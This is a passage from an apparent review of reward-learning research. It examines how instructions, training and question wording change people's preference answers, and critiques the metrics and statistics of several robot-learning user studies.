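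Each experiment had three groups. The researchers steered one towards partial return (the money earned during a segment) and one towards regret (the money wasted), and did not steer the third, a control group. The "match" below is the share of answers that agree with those of someone who always follows the target model exactly. The last column compares how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

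| What changed | Target model | Match, control group | Match, steered group | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Figures on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
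| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

### Showing people the calculation

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return next to it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" The researchers never told people to use the numbers. All three groups had seen both numbers while practising, so the control group knew what they were but had to judge each segment by eye.

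Having the figures on screen raised the match by 20 points or more for both models. The improvement in the learned rewards is harder to credit to the display, because the groups answered different mixtures of queries. Like Knox and colleagues, the researchers collected a second batch of queries, in which one segment ends early, to help the partial-return model. This batch supplied 46% of the queries in the partial-return group but 21% in the control group. The partial-return program might have done better with the partial-return group's data even if nobody had looked at the figures. The regret model does not need such queries, so its improvement is more convincing.

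### Training people to follow a rule

For the training experiment, the researchers kept ten people in each group and gave all three groups the same 500 queries, 50 per person. The partial-return group learned to work out a van's "score so far". They practised on pairs of segments, and the program showed them whether their choices were correct. The instructions also covered what to ignore, such as whether a van looked likely to earn more later. The regret group learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both segments in a pair started from the same cell, so the one with the higher figure always had the lower regret.

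The question changed along with the training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" A person can answer the second question by arithmetic without preferring either path. Even so, about a quarter of the partial-return group's answers did not follow the partial-return rule.

Partial-return training improved the match by 22 points but made the learned reward worse. One cause is that the penalty for a move was ambiguous, since only 72 of the 500 queries included a segment that ended early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial answers to such queries, the partial-return program did better with every group's data.

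That doesn't explain why the control group's answers gave better results than the trained group's. A possible reason is that when people choose by regret and the program assumes partial return, it can learn a "reward" that penalizes each move by the amount of money it wastes. A van that follows this reward drives well, although the penalties are not the assigned prices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this, without testing it, to explain why the partial-return program did well with the regret group's answers. The untrained control group also leaned towards regret, so the same may have happened there to a lesser degree. Whatever the reason, the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards is wrong for the trained group.

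In a follow-up, 30 people had the same lessons in the delivery game and then answered queries about a spaceship game with a different map and different prices. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, with a match of 86.3%, compared with 60.0% for the control group. Regret training did not carry over.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant that focusing was very easy, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The difference is statistically significant, but 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. Participants' ratings of their own skill fit the result better. The regret group rated its ability to calculate regret at 4.6 out of 7, while the partial-return group rated its ability to calculate partial return at 6.0. Calculating regret requires finding the best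 remaining route on an unfamiliar map, which is harder than adding up three moves to get partial return. Training also had less room to help, because the untrained control group's answers already matched regret 72.9% of the time.

In the new game, the regret program learned better rewards from the trained group than from the control group, even though the trained group followed regret no more closely. A closer match therefore can't explain the improvement, which may have been luck. The researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without a significance test, and the graphs come from splitting the same ten people's answers in many different ways.

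### Changing only the question

Training takes time, so the researchers also tried changing only the question. They proposed wordings themselves and chose among them by ranked voting. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, because the researchers couldn't find a tenth for the regret group who passed the comprehension check, and searching longer risked a change in the pool of available participants.

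Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about ten points. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect on the match with regret, which fell slightly. The paper's summary table marks this as a small gain, although its own percentages show a decrease.

As in the coffee-cup study, the significance tests treat repeated answers from the same people as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The control groups in the training and wording experiments provide a rough check on chance variation, because they had the same instructions and question but still differed by 1.1 percentage points on each model. Two groups are too few to estimate that variation well, but a ten-point shift looks real by comparison, while a one-point shift could be chance.

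The researchers also tried new wordings in a version of the game with tunnels, which drop the van at another tunnel chosen at random. Taking a tunnel can be the right decision and still turn out badly. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while a third model, change in expected return, also counts where the van ended up. The researchers wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer ten people towards this third model. The wording did not significantly change how well that model fitted their answers, but it made the answers fit regret significantly better.

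### Did people's objective stay the same?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people use their reward function and left the function itself alone. They have decent grounds for this, since participants learned the prices before answering, the prices stayed the same within each game, and the researchers excluded people by much the same rules as in the earlier study. They also argue that if the training had simply taught people the prices better, one group's answers should have fitted best under both models. Instead, each trained group in the delivery game fitted best under the model it had learned.

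This is a good reply to the idea that better knowledge of the game explains the whole result, but better knowledge could still explain part of it. The regret group's answers also fitted *partial return* slightly better than the control group's did, as we would expect if the lessons had also improved their grasp of the game. The exclusions hint at this too. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but learning to work out the best possible final score may well have taught people the game.

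The larger difficulty is that the researchers held θ\* fixed, but the claim is about θp, which they never observed. People's choices can't show whether θp changed. Suppose a participant faces the earlier choice between crossing brick towards the destination (a partial return of −4) and driving away from it (−3), and picks the second. Perhaps she still wants the van to deliver its parcel and is following an instruction to look only at the score so far. Or perhaps she now thinks nothing after the third move matters, and has chosen the drive with the lower regret under that shorter objective. Both accounts predict the same answer to every query in which the two segments start from the same cell.

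People with different objectives can also give the same answers. Someone who chooses by regret under the assigned objective answers the same way as someone who chooses by partial return under an objective that penalizes each move by the return it loses compared with the best available move. An observer who sees only the choices can always explain a change in the choice rule as a change in the reward.

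The best evidence on this point came after the session, when the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Participants may have overstated their agreement to please the people who taught them, so the lower figure is more believable. It suggests that many in the partial-return group followed the rule without coming to agree with it, which supports the claim that their objective had not changed. It also means that some of their answers did not express what they thought was better.

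A stronger test would let every group drive the van at the end and compare their profits. People given partial-return training should still deliver the parcel as well as the control group if the training had changed only how they answer queries, but they would drive worse if they had started to care only about the next three moves.

### Same objective, same program, different score

Whatever happened inside participants' heads, the answers changed, and a robot learns from the answers. Imagine two studies that both assign brick a cost of $2 and use the same learning program. The program knows every other price and has to infer this one from a large number of answers to the query above. In one study, people choose by the score so far, and 27% of them pick the van that crosses the brick. In the other, people say which path they prefer and choose by regret, and 99.8% pick it. (Both figures use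 the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.)

| | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret |
|---|---|---|
| People choose by partial return | Brick costs $2 | Brick costs $10 |
| People choose by regret | Brick *earns* $5 | Brick costs $3 at most |

To explain a 99.8% preference by partial return, the program has to assign the brick segment a total $6 higher than the other segment's −$3. The brick segment's three moves must then add up to $3. Two of them cost $1 each, so the program must assign $5 to crossing the brick.

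With the partial-return program, one study would report a perfect result and the other a robot that prefers brick. A reader who saw only the scores might credit the first study with better participants or a better implementation, when the whole difference came from the instructions. The same problem can distort a comparison within one study. If everyone answers a question about immediate outcomes, a program that assumes partial return has an advantage over one that assumes regret, and a neutral question might reverse the ranking. Researchers who compare learning programs should therefore publish the exact wording of their questions and the training they gave participants, and ideally test each program with more than one version.

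### Which aids would work outside the laboratory

Helping people give clearer answers is legitimate. If a reworded question makes a robot learn better, a manufacturer can put that question in the product. The display of each path's regret is different, because the program must already know the reward to calculate the figures, and a robot that knew the reward would not need to ask its owner which path she preferred. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the display requires a known reward and present it as a proof of concept.

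They describe the training as practical, but the main version also needed the correct answers in advance, because the program marked people's practice choices right or wrong using the same prices it would later have to infer. Only the follow-up tested training as a company might use it, with lessons in one game and queries in another. In that test, regret training failed to change how people chose.

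Even partial-return training carried over to the new game only because the researchers taught people the values used to score it. A person at home has no such values for her own preferences, so she couldn't calculate a score for a mug's path, even if she had learned to add scores well. Of the three aids, only the reworded question doesn't require this calculation.

### People who know they are training a system

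All these participants were answering for an experimenter. People may also change their behaviour because they know a machine will learn from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training. Each person responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half apparently from an AI and half from other people. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (t = 2.62, p = 0.01), but the two groups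 responded similarly to higher offers.

People training the AI might have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later, so in a second experiment Treiman and colleagues told 107 people that only others would face the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and about as many as the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves. In every round, a webcam icon reminded both training groups that the AI was learning, which is an unusually blunt demand characteristic. The researchers never explained how the AI would learn, so people had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

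People can change their behaviour without changing what they value. A participant may care about money and fairness exactly as before, but rejecting a low offer may now also make the AI's future offers fairer. A program that didn't account for this would overestimate how much she dislikes unfair splits. Similarly, someone teaching a robot arm might push the mug lower than she wants it because she expects the robot to learn only part of the correction.

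Not everyone changes their choices when those choices will train an AI. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but didn't read how the AI would use them, and they behaved like people who had heard nothing about training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers, but they had chosen to read it, so they may already have cared more about fairness.

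The effect can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited people back to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour. A researcher who wants to compare what people teach a robot with what they ordinarily choose should therefore record the ordinary choices first.

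## Naming the goals and showing examples: tabletop robot studies of 2026

In the delivery game, participants learned the value of everything that could happen to the van. A robot arm on a cluttered table has no such list of values. Several studies from 2026 instead told people in words what the arm should do, sometimes adding a few example motions. Participants then knew which features mattered, but not the exact weights the researchers used to score the robots.

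### Four goals and a hint from the robot

A person who demonstrates a task can't attend to everything at once. If she moves past a laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter to her or she wasn't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, proposed that the robot look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, name them, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.

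In a user study published in May, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. The researchers gave participants four goals and repeated them before each of three conditions: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried out the motion it currently rated best. In the explanation condition, it said which feature it was uncertain about and asked the participant to focus on that. Participants moved the arm by hand, giving three demonstrations in each condition for each of two neglected features, distance from people and distance from the laptop.

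The researchers combined each set of three with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a reward from the two together. They scored it by normalised reward. The learned reward picks its favourite paths from a large test set, and the researchers check how good those paths are under the assigned objective:

normalised reward = (average assigned reward of the chosen paths − lowest in the test set) / (highest − lowest)

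Merker and colleagues mention only dividing by the range. Subtracting the lowest value as well puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and does not affect the changes they report.

As an example, suppose the test set has five paths, the assigned weights are (1, 1), and the robot picks its best two.

| Path | Closeness to table | Distance from laptop | Assigned reward | Reward with learned weights (1, 0.2) | Reward with learned weights (1, 0.6) |
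|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

A robot that has mostly overlooked the laptop learns the weights (1, 0.2) and picks paths 1 and 3. The average assigned reward of these paths is 1.4, so the robot's normalised reward is (1.4 − 0.6) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 0.80. If new demonstrations move the weights to (1, 0.6), the robot picks paths 1 and 2 and scores 0.95, an increase of 0.15. The correct weights also score 0.95, as does any laptop weight between 0.5 and 6. Like regret, normalised reward measures how well the robot would behave and can be insensitive to large errors in the weights.

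In the simulations, the robot picked 20 paths from a test set of 10,000 with many different start and end points. All 20 can come from places where it is easy to satisfy every goal at once, so a robot could score well without knowing what to do when keeping the mug low means passing close to the laptop.

The average change in normalised reward was −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after a rollout and +0.021 after an explanation (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). A negative change means the new demonstrations made the learned reward worse. The gap of 0.039 between the explanation and unguided conditions is statistically clear, but it is only about 4% of the distance between the worst and best test paths.

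### How the robot reads a focused demonstration

This result depends on how the robot weights the demonstrations. The usual Boltzmann model has a single β for how reliably a person pursues her objective. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how carefully she attended to it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

For the earlier demonstrations, the robot sets a low β on the neglected feature and a high β on the others, and it reverses these settings for demonstrations that follow an explanation.

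Suppose a participant can choose between two paths for moving a mug. One keeps the mug upright but passes near the laptop, scoring 0.9 for uprightness and 0.3 for distance. The other tilts the mug but stays farther away, scoring 0.5 and 0.8. She has just heard that the robot is unsure about the laptop, so she demonstrates the path that stays farther from it. The robot starts with two equally probable candidates for her weights on uprightness and distance, (1, 1) and (0.2, 1). The second gives little importance to avoiding spills. If the robot uses β = 5 for both features, three such demonstrations raise the second candidate's probability from 50% to 75%. If it sets β to zero for uprightness, both candidates explain her choice equally well, so the probability stays at 50% and the robot does not infer from her focus on the laptop that she cares little about spills.

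The main comparison used this weighting only in the explanation condition. When the researchers removed it, the change in normalised reward in that condition fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the unguided condition. Hearing the explanation was therefore not enough to make people's demonstrations more useful to a learning program without the weighting. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

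Merker and colleagues argue that the robot should use the weighting only after an explanation, because otherwise there is no way to tell what the person was concentrating on. This argument is good for the new demonstrations but weaker for the earlier ones. The method identifies the neglected feature before the robot asks for anything, so the robot could have discounted that part of the earlier demonstrations in all three conditions. Comparing the conditions that way would better show what the explanation itself adds.

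Most participants said they had emphasised the named feature after an explanation, which is some evidence that they did what the weighting assumes. After a rollout, they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, which fits the earlier evidence that people struggle to infer an objective from behaviour. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts, and two preferred no guidance.

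### How far is "away from the laptop"?

Participants who heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop interpreted this in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the arm as far away as possible. The average score for distance from the laptop was almost the same without guidance (0.378) and after an explanation (0.380), but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. The standard deviation for distance from people also rose, from 0.022 to 0.099.

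Everyone had heard the same goal. From "Stay away from the laptop", a person can infer that more distance is better, which gives the sign of the weight, but not how much tilt or height to accept in exchange for another ten centimetres. The assigned objective set this trade-off by giving all four features a weight of 1. Participants could not have worked it out from a list of four goals, because they would have needed to know both the weights and the units. The uprightness feature is essentially the cosine of the mug's tilt, so tipping an upright mug by 30 degrees lowers it by about 0.13. If the researchers measured distance in metres without rescaling it, that tilt would count as much as about 13 centimetres of distance from the laptop.

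Instructions can convey amounts if they include numbers. For example, "accept a detour of up to 20 centimetres to stay 10 centimetres farther from the laptop" would fix one of the ratios. Participants would probably find several such rules hard to apply at once, but the experimenter could test whether they had understood them. Whenever Mirenzi and Admoni's robot stated what it had learned, participants had to restate it in their own words before continuing, and they could answer "not sure". Asking participants to restate the assigned objective in the same way would test their understanding and also show whether they had any amounts in mind.

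### Naming the feature in preference queries

In October, Merker and colleagues published a second study, in which people answered preference queries instead of moving the arm. Another 12 people heard the same four goals and, before each condition, watched three example motions chosen under the assigned reward. They then saw pairs of simulated motions, ten pairs for each of two neglected features, and clicked on the motion they preferred in each pair.

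The study had a two-by-two design, and every participant completed all four combinations. One factor was the robot's prior, which is what it believed about the weights before the first question. With the ordinary prior, the robot took the initial demonstrations at face value. With the informed prior, it kept what it had learned from them about the well-demonstrated features, started afresh on the neglected one, and assumed that irrelevant objects had weights near zero. Because the robot chooses the questions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, the informed prior leads it to ask about the neglected feature. The other factor was whether the robot named this feature and asked participants to focus on it.

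Both factors improved normalised reward after ten answers, with F(1,11) = 126.68 for the prior and 71.92 for the explanation (both p < 0.001). Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and this interaction was also significant (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). Each cell below is compared with the ordinary prior without an explanation.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
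| Ordinary prior | (baseline) | Better, p = 0.001 |
| Informed prior | Better, p = 0.003 | Best, p < 0.001 |

The large F values show that the benefit was consistent across participants, but not necessarily that it was large. For the prior, the average benefit was about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the individual benefits. The design made consistency easier because every participant's robot began each task with the same beliefs, which came from a simulated demonstrator who ignored one feature completely.

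The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant features in all conditions. This helped isolate the effects of the prior and the explanation, but it limits the claim. The experiment shows that people can help a robot fill a gap in its knowledge when the robot has been told where the gap is, but not that the robot can find the gap in a real person's demonstrations. If the robot picked the wrong feature, it would discard something it had learned correctly and direct people's attention to the wrong place. Merker and colleagues saw the first problem in simulation, where the robot sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and so started with a lower normalised reward.

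The explanation also changed how the robot interpreted the answers, because it then assumed they depended only on the named feature. In the May study, the researchers separated the two effects by switching the weighting on and off, but they report no such comparison for the October participants. They could have reanalysed the existing answers under both assumptions, although the robot had chosen each question using only one of them.

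One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", which the four goals did not specify. Another preferred to choose their own balance of the features. If participants follow the instruction and consider only the laptop, their answers do not show how much the laptop matters compared with a spill.

The same gap appeared in the simulations. With one neglected feature, the robot that used both the informed prior and an explanation improved quickly at first, then got worse as it received more answers. Merker and colleagues limit the weight vector to a length of 1, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Suppose four features matter equally, with a weight of 0.5 each. If repeated answers about the laptop push its weight up to 0.9, the other three, if still equal, can be at most about 0.25 each. The robot then treats the laptop as more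 than three times as important as a spill, although the person never said it was. The researchers suggest widening people's attention again once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but leave the timing to future work.

When the robot named a feature, participants found the questions easier to answer (F(1,11) = 15.31, p = 0.002) and reported less workload. As in the delivery game, much of the assigned objective is common sense. Neither study included a group that received no goals, so it is hard to know how much the instructions contributed.

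### Instructions that define the right answer

*CRED* relied more openly on instructions, which were meant to define the true weights. The 25 participants answered six preference queries with each of three methods on each task. On the tabletop task, where the instruction was to avoid electronics, the assigned weights were −2 for electronics, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. On a navigation task, the instructions said to avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might be less energy efficient. The assigned weights were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for paved and concrete surfaces. From these instructions, a participant could reasonably conclude that asphalt was worse than grass, but not that it was two and a half times as bad.

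The researchers scored each method by reward correlation, the ordinary correlation between the assigned and learned rewards across a grid of feature combinations. If the features vary independently and by the same amount across the grid, this equals the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, so we can estimate how much a misunderstanding would lower the correlation. The examples below assume such a grid, a robot that perfectly learns what the participant has in mind, and a participant who gives no weight to fruit or accessories.

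| How the participant weighs electronics against path length | Reward correlation |
|---|---|
| Equally | 0.95 |
| 2 to 1, as assigned | 0.998 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Only electronics matter | 0.89 |

On the tabletop task, *CRED* had a median correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for a method that showed random motions in random scenes and 0.51 for one that showed variations on the robot's current best guess. In the idealised grid, any ratio from about 1.2 to 4.3 gives a score of 0.97 or more. The median is therefore good evidence that the robot learned to avoid electronics, but weak evidence that it learned how long a detour to take. In the actual grid, features with a wider range count for more, so the exact limits would differ.

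The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size. With 25 people, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold if the four largest differences went against *CRED*, even if the other 21 favoured it. Whether the main tabletop result is significant may therefore depend on the few outliers and how they understood one sentence. A comprehension check before the queries would have helped the researchers interpret these cases.

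### A study of spoken feedback that showed the objective

In *QuickLAP* (2026), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combined physical corrections with speech, but they showed participants the objective instead of describing it in words. In a pilot study, 12 expert users watched a robot arm follow the desired path around a block and then corrected the arm with a hand controller while speaking. In the main study, 15 non-experts watched the desired behaviour of a simulated car and then corrected it with a steering wheel and spoken comments. As in the coffee-cup study, a single desired motion is consistent with many possible weights.

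Here the participants supplied words, and the robot had to turn them into amounts. One language model identifies which features a comment refers to, and a second proposes how far to change each weight and reports its confidence. The prompts in *QuickLAP* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, specify a change between 0 and 6 in size. A person who says "Stay away from the cones!" therefore names the feature but leaves the language model to supply the number.

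The number can have a large effect. The robot updates each weight by

θ̂ new = θ̂ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the change that the physical correction made to the feature, μ is the language model's proposed change, and Λ controls how strongly the robot holds on to its old weight. The variance σ² shrinks as the language model becomes more confident. With Λ = 1 and the paper's formula for σ² on its simplest settings, a confidence of 0.9 gives σ² ≈ 0.012. If the correction changes the feature by 0.3, a proposed change of 1 raises the weight by 0.99, and a proposed change of 3 raises it by 2.97. The physical correction contributes only 0.004 in either case. Two language models could interpret the same sentence equally sensibly and teach the car very different priorities.

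Abi Nader and colleagues scored the robot by the average squared difference between the learned and assigned weights, after normalising both. With non-experts, the error was 0.46 for the full method, 0.57 for a version that updated the weights from language alone, and 0.58 for one that used only physical corrections. The full method was significantly better than both. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. If the researchers scaled the weight vectors to length 1 and used six features, two vectors at right angles would have an error of 0.33. An error of 0.46 would then mean that the learned weights pointed further from the assigned ones than unrelated weights would. The researchers may have scaled them differently, so it is safer to use the scores only to rank the methods.

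They acknowledge that their studies assumed a single optimal behaviour for people to emulate. They consider this assumption realistic for driving, where people often follow the same rules, but less so for settings such as assistive robotics, where people have different goals.

### Simulated people and real ones

All these papers also test their methods on simulated people, whose weights and mistakes the researchers program. In Merker and colleagues' May study and the October one, a simulated demonstrator pursues some features reliably and ignores others completely. When the robot names a feature, the simulated person considers only that feature, and the robot assumes this when it interprets the response.

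Real participants departed from this model in the May study. The method treats wide variation in a feature as a sign that a person neglected it, yet distances from the laptop varied more between participants after they were asked to concentrate on it. This does not directly contradict the method, because the robot measures variation within one person's demonstrations. But if it pooled demonstrations from several people, it might infer that they had neglected the feature they were concentrating on.

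| Comparison | Simulated people | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| *CRED*, tabletop (correlation) | Mean 0.979 | Median 0.97 |
| *CRED*, navigation (correlation) | Mean 0.906 | Median 0.78 |
| Abi Nader and colleagues, driving (error, lower is better) | Language only 0.202, full method 0.206, in the most complex scene | Language only 0.57, full method 0.46 |
| Merker and colleagues, adding an explanation to the ordinary prior | Levels off at a lower reward | Higher reward after ten answers |

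Abi Nader's team plausibly attributes the driving results to differences between the simulated and real comments. The simulated comments mostly referred to an obstacle or caution around one, while real people said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the robot's features. One person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Physical corrections helped mainly when the language was noisy.

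In the October study, real people benefited from an explanation in a case where simulated people eventually did not. Without an explanation, a simulated person weighs every feature correctly on every question, so directing her attention to one feature only removes information. A real person may already be overlooking some features, so a reminder can help her. The user study also stopped after ten answers, and the real participants' results might have levelled off too after more answers.

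The scores of 0.979 and 0.97 in *CRED* are close but not directly comparable, because the simulated result averages ten people with deliberately varied weights, while all the real participants had the same objective, dominated by electronics. The simulated people also answered more questions. On the navigation task, the method needed about 16 queries to converge, but real participants answered six, so the drop from 0.906 to 0.78 may have little to do with human error. Rerunning the simulation with the weights assigned in the user study and stopping after six queries would test this. Any remaining gap would come from ways the real participants differed from the simulated ones, including how they understood the instructions.

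## When participants follow their own preferences

In the October study by Merker and colleagues, one participant wanted to choose their own balance of the four features. A robot that acted on that wish could only lower its score under an assigned objective, although a robot in someone's home ought to act on it. Some researchers have therefore let participants follow their own preferences, but they then need another way to tell whether the robot has learned those preferences.

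### When people disagree with the reward

Simulated robot tasks usually come with a reward written by their designers. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) started a simulated arm with a rough reward based on how close its hand was to an object, then used people's preferences to learn a correction. Five volunteers watched pairs of short animations of the arm opening a window and chose the better of each pair, with a budget of 400 queries. Above each animation, the screen showed its return, the total it had earned under the simulator's own reward. The researchers meant this as a tiebreaker for pairs that were hard to separate.

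In one kind of comparison, most volunteers nevertheless preferred the segment with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring segment can still look clumsy or indirect. The simulator's reward for this task depends on the distance from the hand to the window handle and the distance from the handle to its open position, and has no term for clumsiness. The disagreement is more convincing because volunteers could see the official score on the screen. The paper gives an example but no counts, so it is hard to know how common the disagreement was.

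The volunteers may also have judged segments by something closer to regret than to return, as people did in the delivery game. A segment that begins with the hand already on the handle earns a high return even if the arm then moves badly, so the volunteers could have preferred the other segment without disagreeing with the reward.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Seven of them rated 159 clips of an arm reaching for a red target, and six rated 115 clips of a one-legged robot trying to hop forward. Participants chose their own rating scales and could add a lower level if they saw a clip worse than any before it. The final scales had 4 to 12 levels. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, whereas a simulated rater that goes by return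 alone would mostly rate such clips the same.

Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that human ratings capture preferences the simulator's reward leaves out. Some of those preferences may have come from the researchers, who had told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones and that staying near the target was better than reaching it and leaving. Participants may also have been inconsistent, especially if their standards shifted as they saw more clips. Showing each person some clips twice would have helped show whether their preferences were stable.

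The researchers then trained robots on these ratings and scored them by the simulator's return. Their method, R4, did better than an earlier method on both tasks, scoring −27.65 against −44.62 for reaching and 1,410 against 724 for hopping (higher is better). On the reaching task, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it copes with noisy feedback. But if the unusual ratings expressed real preferences, a robot that learned them faithfully should do less of what the simulator rewards. The small gap could mean that R4 filtered out careless ratings, or that it missed what individual people wanted.

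The reaching clips each lasted a full episode and had an average return of −13.27, so by the simulator's reward the trained robots did worse than the average motion that people had rated. Perhaps 100 ratings per person were too few to learn from, or perhaps the robots had learned to move in a way that their raters would have liked. Nobody can tell which from the return alone, but asking the raters to watch the final robots would have been an easy way to find out.

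Suppose a person agrees with the predefined reward on 85 of 100 test pairs and has good reasons for disagreeing on the other 15. A robot that learned exactly what she wants would agree with the reward 85% of the time, while one that ignored her and copied the reward would score 100%.

Cao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring their trained robots on how often they opened the window, which everyone presumably wanted. Learning to move gracefully would not change a robot's score.

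When participants follow their own preferences, experimenters have no predefined reward to check the robot against. They have tried four main substitutes, but a robot could do well on each of them without learning what the person wants.

| Substitute | What the experimenter checks | A robot that could do well without learning her objective |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Whether the robot predicts answers it was not trained on | One that predicts what most people choose |
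| Stated weights | Whether the learned weights match the ones she gives | One that matches a slider she misread |
| Acceptance of the final behaviour | Whether she chooses or approves what the robot does | One whose only rival is worse |
| Ratings of being understood | Whether she feels that the robot has learned | One that reacts visibly to everything she does |

### Predicting choices that the robot has not seen

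In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) picked a task with no obviously right answer, partly so that they would not have to tell people what to prefer. They asked 25 people to each design four signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds things around a room. The signals were for when the robot was idle, was searching, had the item, or had found the item but needed help to fetch it. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

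The search page showed up to 100 options at a time. Participants tried the ones that looked interesting on the real robot, about 73 each on average, and ignored the rest. The method, called CLEA, treats this browsing as information about which features of a signal matter to people. It describes each behaviour by a list of numbers and adjusts them so that two behaviours a person tried end up closer to each other than to one she ignored. The penalty for getting this wrong is

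max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

Here A and P come from the same group (both tried or both ignored), N comes from the other group, d is the squared distance between two behaviours, and α is a safety margin. If d(A, P) = 0.5, d(A, N) = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. It falls to zero once d(A, N) reaches 0.6.

The features were fitted to these 25 people's browsing, so the same data could not provide a fair test. Dennler and colleagues therefore recruited 42 other people, who each ranked five behaviours at a time in ten rounds. The researchers still used the first group's finished signals to pick the options, by looking for behaviours similar to them. For each person, they trained a model on 70% of the data and used it to predict the choices in the remaining 30%. The most accurate version of the method combined CLEA with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a behaviour and reconstruct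 it. This version predicted 94% to 98% of choices, depending on whether people were ranking videos, sounds or head movements.

Held-out choices test whether the model can predict decisions like the ones a person has already made. This test can expose a bad learner. When the researchers trained a network directly on raw head movements, without learning features first, it predicted only 57% of held-out choices, barely better than chance. But features from an untrained network with random weights did about as well on head movements as the best versions of CLEA. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no method was significantly better than another on head movements. Accurate predictions of head-movement choices are therefore weak evidence that the features captured what people cared about.

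How the experimenter divides the data into training and test sets also matters. Ranking five behaviours produces ten pairs. If the training data show that someone prefers A to B and B to C, a model can predict her choice between A and C without any insight into her taste. Dennler and colleagues do not say whether pairs from one ranking could end up in both sets. Holding back whole rankings for testing would be safer.

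A high score may also reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares. If most people dislike the same shrill sound, a robot that knows nothing about a particular person can still predict that she will avoid it. The comparison did not include a model of popular taste, fitted to other people's rankings and applied unchanged to each new person. Adding one would have shown how much of the accuracy came from learning each person's own preferences.

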